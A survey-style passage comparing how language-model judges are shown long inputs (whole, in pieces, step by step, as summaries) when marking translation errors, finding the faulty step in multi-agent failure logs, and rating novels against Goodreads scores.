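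In the time the focused judge needed, the ordinary judge could have read each group three or four times. Domhan and Zhu did not test whether pooling those readings would have closed the gap. *Beyond Prompts* (Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues, 2026) tested repeated attempts, but on single English–Russian segments, where length is much less of a problem. One reading by GPT-5.4 found 51.5% of the errors experts had marked, with a precision of 46.2%. Asking it to review its list and add what it had missed raised recall to 58.4% and lowered precision to 40.5%. Merging three runs of the same model with the help of Claude Opus 4.6 gave 57.0% recall and 45.9% precision. The extra attempts could therefore account for some of the benefit of focused prompting, but gains of this size would not explain a fourfold difference in the number of reported errors.

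The wording of the prompt mattered more in Popov and colleagues' experiments. With the original GEMBA-MQM prompt, GPT-5.4 found only 24.6% of the errors in these segments. A brief task description with two carefully annotated examples raised this to 51.5% and also slightly improved precision. For comparison, a third human expert scored against the other two reached 46.8% recall and 44.3% precision. GEMBA-MQM evidently misses many errors in short texts too, so some of the errors that focused prompting recovers may have been missed because of a weak prompt. Popov and colleagues did not test their prompt on inputs of different lengths.

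### Longer examples and fine-tuning

The three worked examples in the GEMBA prompt are each about a sentence long, which might lead the judge to give short answers. Domhan and Zhu replaced them with five examples of about the same length as the text to be judged, with longer lists of errors. The judges then reported only slightly more errors in long inputs, and their ranking accuracy still fell substantially. Asking for an overall quality score instead of adding up penalties did not help with long inputs either.

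Fine-tuning worked better. Domhan and Zhu trained GPT-4o on 43,307 translations from the previous year's competition, along with their human annotations. Most were single segments, but 6,530 were documents and 1,305 were groups of five segments. After training, the number of errors GPT-4o reported per document varied much less across the three lengths, and its ranking accuracy stayed high. The improvement extended to Japanese–Chinese and English–Spanish, which were not in the training data.

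This is probably the best evidence for the answer-length explanation. The fine-tuned judge still had to mark the whole text in one answer, with no question directing it to a particular sentence. Apparently it could already find more of the errors before fine-tuning, but had to learn to list more of them when the text was long.

On segments and single documents, the fine-tuned model reported fewer errors than the same model did with the other prompts, and it ranked the systems at least as well. Domhan and Zhu attribute this to its training on human annotations, which mark fewer, better-chosen errors.

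However, training a judge on annotated errors does not always stop length from affecting its output. *Penalizing Length* (2025) reports that the output of AutoMQM, a fine-tuned error marker, changed with passage length even when the translation contained no errors. Anyone who fine-tunes a judge should therefore also test it on error-free texts of several lengths.

### Errors that span several sentences

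None of these results shows whether focused prompting catches structural flaws. The annotators had worked segment by segment, and Domhan and Zhu joined the segment lists to make each document's reference list. They did not test for wrong pronouns, incoherence or inconsistent wording across a document. Yan and colleagues joined WMT annotations in the same way. They warn that the annotators, though told to consider the context, still concentrated on the segment and may have underreported such errors.

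Kim, Zouhar and colleagues (2026), in *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation*, tested how much the human annotations leave out. They built English–Korean documents from segments translated by different systems, so terms, names and levels of politeness could change between segments. Ten professional translators saw each document in full, marked errors and scored every segment out of 100. The mixed documents averaged a score of 86.9 and 2.37 marked errors per segment, and the coherent ones averaged 86.1 and 2.31.

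When raters were given a coherent and a mixed version of the same passage and asked which one read like the work of a single translator, they chose the coherent one in 87.3% of trials. Kim and colleagues conclude that raters notice the difference but the annotation scheme gives them nowhere to record it.

The automatic judges did not penalise the mixed documents either. FALCON, a judge built on GPT-4.1 that receives the full document, gave mixed and unmixed documents average scores only 0.04 points apart. All the automatic metrics ranked the translation systems in the same order on both. The study covers only one language pair, and mixing systems disturbs consistency but doesn't create wrong pronouns or omissions.

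Focused prompting resembles this human set-up in that the judge sees the whole document but is asked about only one small part. Unlike the human set-up, its prompt includes categories for inconsistency and inconsistent use of terms, so the judge has a label for such errors. A label may not be enough. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026) gave the MQM categories to four newer models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3.5-397B, and compared their marks with those of human annotators. The F1 for inconsistency was between 0.01 and 0.05. However, it was only 0.08 between one human and another, so a judge that found every inconsistency would still appear to do badly on these data.

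Planted errors avoid this problem because researchers know where the errors are. In *MetaDocEval*, Dahan, Bawden and Yvon (2026) altered translations into French, Spanish and German by switching past tenses, swapping repeated words for synonyms, changing the gender of pronouns, or removing, repeating and shuffling sentences. They checked whether eight metrics scored the original higher than the altered version. They ran each metric on overlapping windows of text, from one sentence up to the full document, and averaged the window scores.

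No metric reliably captured coherence across a document, and those based on language models did very badly beyond short inputs. Windows of about three sentences worked best overall. A window that short can include a pronoun and the noun it refers to, but not two conflicting statements several pages apart. The pronoun results also come from only 24 altered documents across the three languages.

Another approach, which *TermJudge* (2026) uses for technical terms, is to collect the distant evidence before asking the question. A program finds every occurrence of a term in the source, and a model identifies its translation. If a translation departs from the expected one, GPT-4.1-mini first decides whether it is wrong. If it isn't, the model gets a second prompt showing how the document translates the same concept elsewhere, and judges whether the variation makes sense. For example, a translator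 may reasonably introduce an acronym or avoid a repetition, but an unexplained change of term could make readers think the author means something else.

*TermJudge* agreed with human quality scores better than ten other metrics did on 50 biomedical documents translated by ten systems. These documents average only about 150 words, so the test provides little evidence about inconsistencies between passages that are very far apart. Still, the design does not depend on the judge noticing both passages in a long prompt.

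Changing how a translation is presented can't help automated judges catch every problem that runs through a document. Almaghout and colleagues found that about 60% of the translations meant to be in Egyptian Arabic were in Modern Standard Arabic instead. Human annotators gave these translations zero, as instructed, but the models gave them high scores despite having the same instruction. The evidence was present throughout the text, so showing the models smaller pieces or more context would not have given them any information they lacked.

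### Missing sentences

Because focused prompting can't penalise a missing sentence, Domhan and Zhu recommend the fine-tuned judge where one is available. An ordinary whole-document prompt does include omissions among the errors to mark, but judges differ widely in how well they find them. In the comparison by Almaghout and colleagues, the F1 for omissions was 0.30 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.06 for DeepSeek-V3.1, against 0.36 between human annotators.

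*What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?* combines focused prompting with a length check. The researchers inspect a translation by hand if it is less than 0.8 or more than 1.2 times as long as the source. This catches a translation that breaks off early, but one missing sentence in a document of fifty changes the length by only about 2%, too little to trigger an inspection.

Aligning the sentences is more precise. *Extending Automatic Machine Translation Evaluation to Book-Length Documents* (2025) introduces SEGALE, a method that pairs source and translated sentences and reports the share left unmatched. Tests with SEGALE on book-length translations showed that omissions and additions rose sharply with input length for many open-weight models. Yan and colleagues build a similar check into the score itself by giving every unmatched passage the worst possible mark.

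An evaluator could also run focused prompting in the other direction, asking separately for each source sentence whether the translation conveys it. This works because the source lists everything the translation should contain. A research report has no such list, so the evaluator would first have to write down what a complete report should cover to find out that the report on the app omits side effects.

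## Finding the faulty step in an agent's transcript

Focused prompting keeps the whole translation in view, so it doesn't test how a judge performs before seeing the rest of the text. Agent transcripts allow a more direct comparison. When a team of agents fails at a task, its developers want to know which agent made the mistake and at which step. Several studies have had the same judge look for that mistake in the same logs, shown both whole and step by step.

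Zhang and colleagues ran the first of these comparisons in May 2025. Their dataset, Who&When, contains 184 annotated failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems working on questions from GAIA and AssistantBench, two tests for AI assistants. An algorithm designed the teams behind 126 of the logs, which have 5 to 10 steps each. The other 58 logs come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team that includes a web-browsing agent and a file-reading agent, and have 5 to 130 steps each. The two groups are called the short logs and the long logs below, because length matters more here than who designed the team.

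### What makes an error decisive

A failed run often contains several mistakes, some of them harmless. Zhang and colleagues call a mistake decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. Let Z = 1 if a run fails and Z = 0 if it succeeds. For a failed run τ, keep everything before step t, replace the action at step t with a correct one, and let the later steps change accordingly. If τ′ is the resulting run, the error at step t is decisive when

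Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0.

If several errors meet this condition, the judge has to find the earliest.

Suppose three agents calculate the cost of a school trip. At step 3, one looks up last year's ticket price. At step 5, another replaces it with the current price, and at step 8, the third multiplies that by the wrong number of pupils. Step 8 is the decisive error because correcting it would make the final answer right, while correcting step 3 would not, since step 5 already fixed that mistake.

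Which step counts as decisive can depend on what the other agents do after the correction. Zhang and colleagues adjust the later actions "to ensure correctness". Taken literally, that would also correct the number of pupils, and step 3 would count as decisive after all. Xia and colleagues, who used the same logs in July 2026, instead define the corrected run as one in which the agents carry on as they normally would. If the agents then make another fatal mistake, there may be no decisive step.

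Three experts labeled Who&When by reading the logs rather than rerunning the agents, under guidelines that allowed for some subjectivity. They first chose the agent with the most serious mistake and then one of that agent's steps, so the labeled step may not always be the earliest decisive error.

### Three ways to search a log

Zhang and colleagues call whole-context presentation "all-at-once". The judge reads the task and the full log, then names one agent and one step.

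The step-by-step protocol shows the judge a growing prefix of the transcript and stops at the first step the judge calls an error. The program returns that step and its author, or no answer if the judge accepts every step.

In binary search, the judge reads the full log and says which half contains the most critical mistake, then reads only that half and divides it again until one step remains. A log of 50 steps takes six choices. Because the search never returns to a discarded half, a judge that chose correctly 90% of the time would find the step in only 53% of such logs (0.9⁶).

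For a log of n equally long steps, the all-at-once method processes n steps and binary search processes a little under 2n. Step-by-step processes k(k + 1)/2 steps if it stops at step k. On the long logs, binary search used 34,659 tokens, almost exactly twice as many as all-at-once. Step-by-step used five times as many as all-at-once on these logs, which corresponds to stopping around step 22 of a 50-step log.

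The judge also answers a different question under each protocol, and a step-by-step judge that accepts every step gets both the agent and the step wrong. Only the binary-search prompt has no request for a reason. This probably lowers its accuracy, because the other two protocols became less accurate when Zhang and colleagues removed that request from their prompts.

### GPT-4o's results in 2025

The table shows how often GPT-4o named the right agent and how often it found the exact step, in percent (agent / step). In half the tests, the judge was given the correct answer to the task the agents had failed.

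| Protocol | Short logs, answer known | Short logs, answer unknown | Long logs, answer known | Long logs, answer unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-at-once | 54.3 / 12.5 | 51.1 / 13.5 | 55.2 / 5.3 | 53.4 / 3.5 |
| Step-by-step | 35.2 / 25.5 | 26.0 / 15.3 | 34.5 / 7.0 | 32.8 / 8.8 |
| Binary search | 44.1 / 24.0 | 30.1 / 16.6 | 51.7 / 6.9 | 36.2 / 6.9 |
| Random guess | 29.1 / 19.1 | 29.1 / 19.1 | 12.0 / 4.2 | 12.0 / 4.2 |

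With all-at-once, the judge was 19 to 25 points more accurate at naming the agent at fault. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the judge being able to compare all the agents' behaviour before it decides. The judge's familiarity with typical failures may also have helped on the long logs, where the web-browsing agent was most often at fault and the judge blamed it most often under all three protocols.

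Step-by-step found the exact step more often than all-at-once in all four columns, but the difference is large only in the first. On the long logs, it was right on one more log when the judge knew the answer and three more when it didn't. On the short logs, its lead drops from 13 points to 2 when the judge doesn't know the answer. Knowing the answer may partly make up for not seeing the later steps, because the judge can tell that a step is leading towards the wrong result.

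The published random baseline for the short logs is 19%, but these logs have 5 to 10 steps and average 8.6, so picking a step uniformly at random would succeed at most 13% of the time. The published figure must come from some other way of guessing, perhaps choosing an agent first and then one of its steps. All-at-once scores below the published baseline but about the same as a uniform guess.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the step-level results to the difficulty of retrieving specific information from a long context, but this explanation doesn't fit the short logs well. The protocols differ most on short logs, even though about half of those that Xia and colleagues tested have fewer than 2,500 tokens. Accuracy did fall with length under all three protocols, and on the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, none of them found the exact step more than occasionally. But step-by-step accuracy fell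 the most, when it should have fallen the least if long prompts were the main problem.

Some of the all-at-once judge's misses may be counting errors. That judge has to give the number of the faulty step, counting from zero, while the program keeps count in the step-by-step protocol. A judge that recognises the right passage but miscounts gets no credit for the exact step.

On the long logs, all-at-once overtakes step-by-step if answers within two steps of the faulty one count as correct. With a tolerance of one step, step-by-step still leads 14.7% to 12.1%, but with three, all-at-once leads 30.2% to 18.1%. A developer who will read the surrounding steps anyway may therefore be better off with all-at-once, the cheaper protocol.

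Zhang and colleagues also tested a hybrid in which the all-at-once judge names an agent and the step-by-step judge then examines only that agent's steps. On the long logs, the hybrid found the exact step 12.3% of the time, compared with 7.9% for step-by-step and 4.4% for all-at-once. The first pass named the right agent in 57% of the logs, and the second pass found the step in about a fifth of those. Skipping the other agents' steps leaves far fewer chances for a false alarm to end the search. But the hybrid used 149,177 tokens, more than the other two protocols combined, probably because the second pass got further into the logs before stopping.

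### Newer judges

These accuracy figures are now well out of date. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu et al., October 2026) tested much stronger judges on Who&When. GPT-5.6 Terra found the exact step in 52% of the short logs and 36% of the long ones. Claude Opus 5 scored 51% and 36%, and named the right agent in 82% of the long logs.

The table with these results doesn't name the protocol. The large models' figures probably come from step-by-step judging, because the table also includes seven small open models whose figures are identical to their step-by-step results elsewhere in the paper. Zheng and colleagues give no all-at-once figures for the large models, so the results show how much judges have improved but not which protocol now works better for the best ones.

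Judging by the percentages, the tests used only 63 short and 28 long logs. Terra and Opus 5 differ by just one log on the short set. The long logs here average 29 steps, against 50 in the full dataset, so part of the rise over GPT-4o's 7 to 9% could come from easier logs.

Zheng and colleagues compared the protocols on the seven small models, which range from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. On the short logs, six of them identified the exact step more often with the all-at-once protocol, by margins of one to eight logs, contrary to the 2025 pattern. Xia and colleagues found the same reversal in three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, but not in GPT-4o. *DeFA* (2026) reproduced the 2025 pattern in all three judge models it tested on the full set of 184 logs. The table shows exact-step accuracy in these comparisons.

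| Judge | Logs | All-at-once | Step-by-step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (Xia and colleagues) | 42 short | 11.9% | 19.0% |
| Three small models (Xia and colleagues) | 42 short | 16.7–23.8% | 2.4–9.5% |
| Seven small models (Zheng and colleagues) | 63 short | 11.1–23.8% | 7.9–22.2% |
| Seven small models (Zheng and colleagues) | 28 long | 0–10.7% | 0–10.7% |
| Three models (*DeFA*) | 184, both kinds | 14.7–17.9% | 22.3–27.2% |

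In *DeFA*, all-at-once was again the most accurate at naming the agent, at about 62% against 41 to 47%. When a miss by one step counted as correct, its accuracy at naming the step rose from at most 18% to about 46%, and it overtook step-by-step. This is partly because the test includes the short logs, where the three steps accepted as correct can be a third of the log.

A weak judge may do worse step by step because it is more likely to flag a correct step before it reaches the faulty one. But the small models' results are close to guessing under both protocols. On Zheng and colleagues' short logs, they average 18% all at once and 13% step by step. Asking for the agent first and then the step, much as in the hybrid, gave 12%.

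The wording of the prompt may matter more than the protocol for these models. On Xia and colleagues' 42 short logs, Qwen-7B found the exact step in 1 log with the baseline step-by-step method and in 7 with their own version of it, before any training. With the all-at-once method, it found the step in 8. The prompt in their version names the agent that has just acted and asks the judge to focus on errors that "clearly derail the process", which may have prevented false alarms over minor faults.

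Xia and colleagues then trained the judge with a system called AgentLocate. The judge first proposes an agent and a step. Three evaluators, copies of the same model with different prompts, read the log and the proposal, then give their own answers with a confidence between 0 and 1. The system adds up the confidence behind each answer and picks the answer with the highest total. It uses the proposal, the evaluators' reasons and the chosen answer to fine-tune the judge.

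After training, Qwen-7B found the exact faulty step in 38% of the short logs when it read each log all at once and 33% when it read step by step. On the 24 long logs, it found nine steps reading step by step and four reading all at once. Two of the other three judges also did better step by step on the long logs, but by only one or two logs. So even a small model can work well with a growing prefix once it has learned which errors to report. However, the evaluators see the complete log in both modes, so the step-by-step judge had learned from assessments made with the whole run visible.

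### What the model's activations reveal

Zheng and colleagues also tested whether the small models fail to detect the faulty step or detect it but don't report it. They used a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations instead of its written answer. For each step of a log, the probe takes the activations x at the step's last token, rescales them and computes a score,

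s = w · x + b.

Zheng and colleagues fitted the weights w and the constant b on logs with known faulty steps. The probe then scores every step in a new log and picks the one with the highest score as the faulty step.

On the short logs, the probes found the exact faulty step 37 to 48% of the time, depending on the model, while no prompting method exceeded 24%. On the long logs, the probes reached 18 to 29%, while prompting reached at most 18%. The activations therefore contained information about the faulty step, and much of the failure arose when the model turned that information into an answer.

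These models process text from left to right, so the activations at step 5 can't depend on step 6. The probe therefore scores each step using only the text a step-by-step judge would have seen, but it compares all the scores before choosing a step. Its success suggests that hiding the later steps is a smaller problem for these models than having to decide yes or no at each step.

However, unlike the prompted judge, the probe learned from labelled failures, so it may have learned which agents tend to fail, or how far into a run failures tend to occur, without assessing the content of the step. A classifier given only the agent's name and the step number would be a useful control.

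A second experiment gives more direct evidence that the models can use this information. Zheng and colleagues identified attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens a model draws on, that focused on the faulty step in the training logs. On a new log, the researchers used these heads to pick a step and fed the result into other heads that shape the written answer. For all seven models, this intervention found the exact step more often than any prompting method, on both short and long logs. Its best result on the short logs was 38%, well below the 52% that GPT-5.6 Terra reached through prompting alone.

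### Errors that later steps repair or reveal

Stopping at the first suspected error also causes a problem that even a better judge can't fully avoid. Whether an error is decisive depends on later steps, which the judge hasn't read when it stops.

In one of Xia and colleagues' examples, a user asks how much someone could earn by collecting bottles, using figures from Wikipedia. From step 2 to step 5, a recycling expert fails to find the price paid per bottle. At step 6, a validation expert makes the decisive error by using an assumed price instead. A strict step-by-step judge would stop at the first failed search and blame the recycling expert, although the team could still have found the price. The validation expert later says someone should check Wikipedia again, but the run ends with the wrong answer. If the team had followed this advice, the assumed price might have done no harm, even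 though the log up to step 6 would have been the same.

Other errors look reasonable until their consequences appear. *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a web search that fails because an agent made the query too restrictive. The problem becomes visible only when another agent reports that there are no results, and judges often blame that second agent. A step-by-step judge that accepts the query and objects to the report cannot go back and change its answer about the query.

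An all-at-once judge can trace the missing results back to the query, but often doesn't. Xia and colleagues found that all-at-once judges wrongly blamed verification and web-browsing agents more often than any others. These agents tend to work late in a run, when earlier mistakes first become visible. They are also among the agents most often at fault, so some of the wrong accusations could reflect how often they fail.

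Ma and colleagues try to correct for this by working out which steps depend on the output of earlier ones, then estimating how much the result would improve if a given step had gone well. They report finding the exact step in 36.2% of short logs and 18.2% of long ones, well above GPT-4o's results under the three original protocols. The comparison may be uneven, because their baseline figures match Zhang and colleagues' results on the full dataset, but they say they set aside only a tenth of the logs for testing.

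Ma and colleagues also tested whether their diagnoses were useful. For 50 failed runs, GPT-4o revised the step their method had identified as faulty, and the agents continued from there. The success rate was 37.8%, compared with 15.4% without a repair and 18.3% after a random change. Few evaluations of failure-finding methods check a diagnosis by acting on it. One successful rerun doesn't prove that a step was decisive, since agents sometimes succeed on another attempt even after a random change. Ma and colleagues did not try repairs based on an all-at-once or step-by-step diagnosis, so their results can't be used to rank those protocols.

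The judge can assess each step fairly and still know how the run ended. *CoLFA* (2026) has it assess each action against what the agent knew at the time, then use later steps to check whether a correction changed the error's role in the failure. The judge picks the decisive step from a set of candidates in a single call. In the bottle example, it could recognise that the failed searches were recoverable and that the assumed price was the error nobody fixed.

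A simpler change would be to let the step-by-step judge continue to the end, record every objection and choose among them afterwards. This would prevent an early false alarm from hiding the real error, but the judge would no longer save computation by stopping early.

### One decisive step or several

All these accuracy figures are based on the assumption that each log has one correct answer. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, by In, Kim and colleagues (2026), questions that assumption. For their benchmark, MP-Bench, three experts independently examined every step of 289 failed runs and marked the steps that contributed to the failure. The work took about 346 hours.

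Of the steps marked by at least one expert, only 16.2% were marked by all three, and 56.1% were marked by just one. Some disagreements came from different ideas of how the agents should have approached the task. For instance, one expert might expect the agents to search the web first, while another would accept starting with code.

MP-Bench therefore scores a ranking of steps instead of a single answer. The judge reads each whole log at once, three times, and the steps are ranked by how often it marks them. The score, nDCG, is higher when the steps marked by the most experts come first, and a perfect order scores 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on runs by the hand-built team, compared with 0.13 for random rankings, and 0.79 on runs by automatically designed teams, compared with 0.31 for random rankings.

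Combining readings from different models raised the score more than repeating readings with the same model. On the hand-built team's runs, one reading each by GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model GPT-oss-120B scored 0.50 when combined, higher than three readings by any one of them.

From these results, In and colleagues conclude that the poor performance on Who&When came from its single-answer labels and not from the judges. The labels probably explain part of it. If two steps are equally defensible and only one counts, even an excellent judge will be marked wrong about half the time. But MP-Bench's task is also easier. Its experts marked every step that contributed to the failure, so they could disagree about minor errors and still agree on the decisive one. And GPT-5.6 Terra's much higher score than GPT-4o's on the original labels suggests that the older judges were missing errors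 that a better judge could find.

Ambiguous labels can also favour one protocol over another. When several steps in a log are plausible answers, a step-by-step judge tends to return the earliest, while an all-at-once judge can choose the most serious. Who&When defines the target as the earliest decisive error, but its annotators began with the most serious mistake. Results on MP-Bench don't yet show how much this matters, because In and colleagues tested only all-at-once judging.

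Planting the error makes it clearer which step was faulty. According to *ReCast* (2026), Who&When Pro, a successor with 12,326 failed runs, was built by inserting one error into a successful run and keeping the result only if the run then failed. The original run shows that the task could succeed without the error, so the label is based on an actual change of outcome. However, planted errors may be easier to recognise than natural ones, and the files can contain information left over from building the benchmark that reveals where the errors are, which *BLADE* (2026) removed. Some runs in the new dataset still have more than one acceptable answer, according to *DeFA*.

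### Transcripts too long to show in full

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Zheng et al., 2026) found that giving the judge the complete execution trace can substantially improve its accuracy. But some runs are now far too long for one prompt. Transect, a tool from the UK AI Security Institute, is one way to handle them. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris et al., 2026) demonstrates the tool on a run in which an agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a machine learning paper. The run generated almost 13 million tokens, 89% of them from 79 sub-agents.

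Transect's standard method divides a run into phases, such as building a benchmark or drafting a manuscript. The judge reads a digest of each of the main agent's turns. Each digest contains the names of the tools the agent used and excerpts of up to 300 characters from its message, its reasoning and each instruction to a sub-agent. The judge gets 40 digests at a time, along with the label of the preceding phase. This resembles a running summary, except that a single label replaces everything from earlier batches.

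Digests make it practical to read a long run, but a judge searching them for the faulty step couldn't find some errors. A wrong number 2,000 characters into a message wouldn't appear in the digest. Digests also leave out what the tools returned, so a judge might read that a test had passed without seeing the output that showed it failing. Transect links each label to the original turns, where a person can check it.

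For the machine learning paper, Pilditch and colleagues used a more detailed method, in which the judge read each of the main agent's 580 outputs in full, with up to three outputs before and after it. The judge could therefore notice an immediate correction, which a growing prefix would hide, but not one that came 50 turns later.

The judge labeled the research activity in each output five times, and all five labels matched for 82% of outputs. Only two outputs were labeled as forming a hypothesis. The agent may have rarely formed hypotheses, or the judge may have missed them when an output also contained other work, since each output could have only one label. Pilditch and colleagues warn that consistent labels may still be wrong, and that checking them would require independent labels from human experts.

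## Rating novels chapter by chapter

Like the longest agent runs, a novel can be too long for one prompt, but thousands of people may have finished and rated it. Yang and Jin used such ratings to compare whole-context presentation with three ways of reading in pieces. Their benchmark, LongStoryEval, covers 600 novels published between 2024 and January 2025, with an average length of 121,000 tokens and a maximum of 397,000. The reference score for each novel is its average rating on the review site Goodreads, out of five stars.

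Yang and Jin set aside 150 of the books for testing. They chose judges whose training data ended before 2024, so that it could not include the books or their reviews.

### One book under four protocols

One of the test books is *Remedial Magic* by Melissa Marr, a fantasy romance of 88,407 words about a librarian who discovers that she is a witch. Its premise includes a magical community college. Readers gave it 2.90 stars, tied for the lowest rating in the test set.

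Under every protocol, the judge gets the book's title, genres and premise. It reviews the book on eight aspects, such as plot, characters and emotional impact, and scores each aspect and the whole book from 0 to 100.

In one pass, the judge reads the whole novel and answers once. *Remedial Magic* is probably about 115,000 tokens long, so it would just fit within the judges' 128,000-token limit. Many of the other books would not, and Yang and Jin ran this test only on the books that fit.

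When the evaluator averages chapter scores, the judge is given a plot summary of the earlier chapters but not its earlier scores. The ending counts no more than any other chapter, so if the last of 30 chapters scored 30 points below the rest, it would lower the average by one point.

With updating, the judge also receives its earlier reviews and scores and revises them, and its revision after the last chapter is the verdict on the book. This is closer to how a person's opinion develops. For example, the judge could take off 20 points at the end if the resolution ruins the story.

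In the summary protocol, the judge reads only a few excerpts, short character profiles and a plot summary of up to 1,000 words, which a model builds up chapter by chapter. The judge could notice that the college plays a smaller part in the novel than in the premise if the summary makes that clear.

GPT-4o did make this complaint in a critique that Yang and Jin print, and it also criticized the forced marriages and altered memories at the end. It still gave the plot 3.5 out of 5 and the characters 4.0. Yang and Jin found that models tend to focus on a book's strengths and give good scores to books that readers disliked. Asking the models for both advantages and disadvantages made them too harsh.

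### How closely the scores match readers' ratings

Yang and Jin measure agreement with Kendall's rank correlation, which compares two rankings pair by pair. Let C be the number of pairs of books that the judge and the readers put in the same order, and D the number they put in opposite orders. Leaving ties aside,

τ = (C − D) ÷ (C + D).

Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and about 0 for unrelated ones. The share of pairs in the right order is (1 + τ)/2. The table gives τ times 100 for the overall score.

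| Judge | One pass, shorter books only | Chapter scores averaged | Updated after each chapter | One verdict from a summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.5 | 15.2 | 10.9 | 13.4 |
| DeepSeek-v2.5 | 4.8 | 15.1 | 11.6 | 14.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | – | 12.3 | 9.3 | 9.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | – | 13.8 | 9.9 | 13.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | – | 11.6 | 6.7 | 12.4 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | – | 9.0 | 4.2 | 8.3 |

These values are all low. GPT-4o's best result, 15.2, means it put 57.6% of pairs in the same order as the readers, where chance would give 50%. Its one-pass result corresponds to 52.8%. The survey *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026) reports a similar weakness across the field, with model ratings that are good at ranking story-writing systems against each other but show only moderate to weak agreement with people on individual stories.

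Some of the disagreement is unavoidable. Five of the test books have a rating of 3.69 and three have 3.70, and ranking a 3.70 book below a 3.69 one lowers a judge's score as much as ranking the best book below the worst.

With only 150 books, chance could also affect the results. If a judge's scores were unrelated to the ratings, τ times 100 would vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 5.5. The one-pass results, which come from even fewer books, are therefore hard to distinguish from guessing. The 4.3-point gap between averaging and updating for GPT-4o could also be partly chance. Averaging and summarizing both beat updating for all six judges, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but the six results aren't independent because the judges rated the same books.

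The one-pass column can't be compared directly with the others because only they cover all 150 books. But Yang and Jin report that one-pass critiques were often generic, even when they asked the judge to summarize the book first. The one-pass judge may have had more trouble reading the novel than rating it, since a judge working from a summary built up chapter by chapter also gives a single verdict on the whole book. Running all four protocols on the shorter books would test this explanation.

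Other changes to the set-up mattered about as much as the protocol. When Yang and Jin removed the definitions of the eight aspects from the summary protocol's prompt, DeepSeek-v2.5's result fell from 14.4 to 10.4. When GPT-4o-mini wrote the summaries instead of GPT-4o, GPT-4o's result as a judge fell from 13.4 to 10.1. They do not consider this drop significant, but it is nearly as large as the gap between averaging and updating.

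Training made a much bigger difference. Yang and Jin fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 176,000 reader reviews of the other 450 books to create NovelCritique. It reads only summaries and scores 27.7 (64% of pairs in the right order), up from 12.4 for the same model without this training. Apparently, the untrained judges didn't know what readers like and couldn't learn it from the book, however it was presented.

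### Why updating did worse

Yang and Jin give two explanations for why updating gave weak results. At every step, the judge has to understand a new chapter and decide how it changes the existing verdict. They also think that inconsistency in the judge's answers builds up over many updates. GPT-4o's scores varied between runs even at temperature zero, a setting meant to make a model's answers repeatable, so they averaged five runs.

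If the double task lowers the correlation, weaker models should lose more. When updating replaced averaging, Mixtral lost more than half its correlation and GPT-4o lost just over a quarter. But the absolute losses were almost the same, at 4.8 and 4.3 points, so this is only weak evidence for that explanation.

Inconsistency could build up when a judge updates a running score after each chapter. Suppose each judgment contains an independent random error with standard deviation σ. The average of n separate chapter scores then has an error of σ/√n. If each update instead adds a new error to the old score and nothing corrects the earlier ones, the final error is σ√n. With 25 chapters and a σ of 5 points, the errors are 1 point for the average and 25 points for the running score. Real judges' running scores should have a smaller error than this, since a later chapter can lead them to correct an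 earlier misjudgment.

However, Yang and Jin also noticed that a judge that scored the early chapters highly tended to keep its scores high when later chapters had problems, and that low early scores persisted in the same way. This anchoring makes a score move too little, whereas accumulated random errors make it move too much. For all six judges, the plot score matched readers' ratings only about half as well with updating as with averaging, but on emotional impact, updating did better for three of the six. Random errors should affect all the aspects, so plot scores may have a more specific problem, possibly because plots often fail late in a book, when the judge's score is already anchored.

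Earlier work on summarizing books gives some support to the idea that errors accumulate. In *BooookScore*, Chang, Goyal and colleagues (2023) compared two workflows for books that exceed a model's context limit. In hierarchical merging, adapted from a 2021 method by Wu and colleagues, the model summarizes each chunk separately and then merges the summaries until one remains. In incremental updating, it reads the chunks in order and revises a single running summary. Yang and Jin used incremental updating to produce their summaries, and their updating protocol revises a running verdict in the same way.

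Chang and colleagues had GPT-4 summarize 100 recent books both ways. Human annotators marked 840 coherence errors, such as unexplained characters and missing motives, in the updated summaries and 353 in the merged ones. The updated summaries were longer, but they also had more errors per 100 sentences, about 22 against 13. They did keep more detail. Larger chunks, which mean fewer updates, substantially improved Claude 2's updated summaries but not its merged ones. Errors accumulating across updates would produce this pattern, although larger chunks also give the model more context at each step.

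A few changes to Yang and Jin's experiment could separate the explanations:

- Use two calls per chapter, one to review the chapter and one to revise the verdict. An improvement would point to the double task.
- Divide the same book into 5, 10 and 40 pieces, and record how far repeated runs drift apart after each piece. If errors accumulate, more updates should mean more drift and less agreement with readers.
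- Hide the earlier reviews and scores but still ask for a verdict on the book so far. If the judge then does as well as averaging, the old verdicts were causing the trouble.

Updating was also the slowest and most expensive protocol. Evaluating the test set five times with GPT-4o cost $499 and took 71 hours with updating, $416 and 51 hours with averaging, and $94 and 13 hours when judging from summaries. The summary protocol is cheap partly because all five runs share one summary, so it would save less if the evaluator needed only one run.

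### What a summary loses

A judge can predict a novel's ratings almost as well from chapter summaries as from the full text. When Yang and Jin replaced the overall summary with a summary of every chapter, GPT-4o reached 14.9 and DeepSeek-v2.5 reached 15.1, nearly the same as when the models read and scored each chapter in full.

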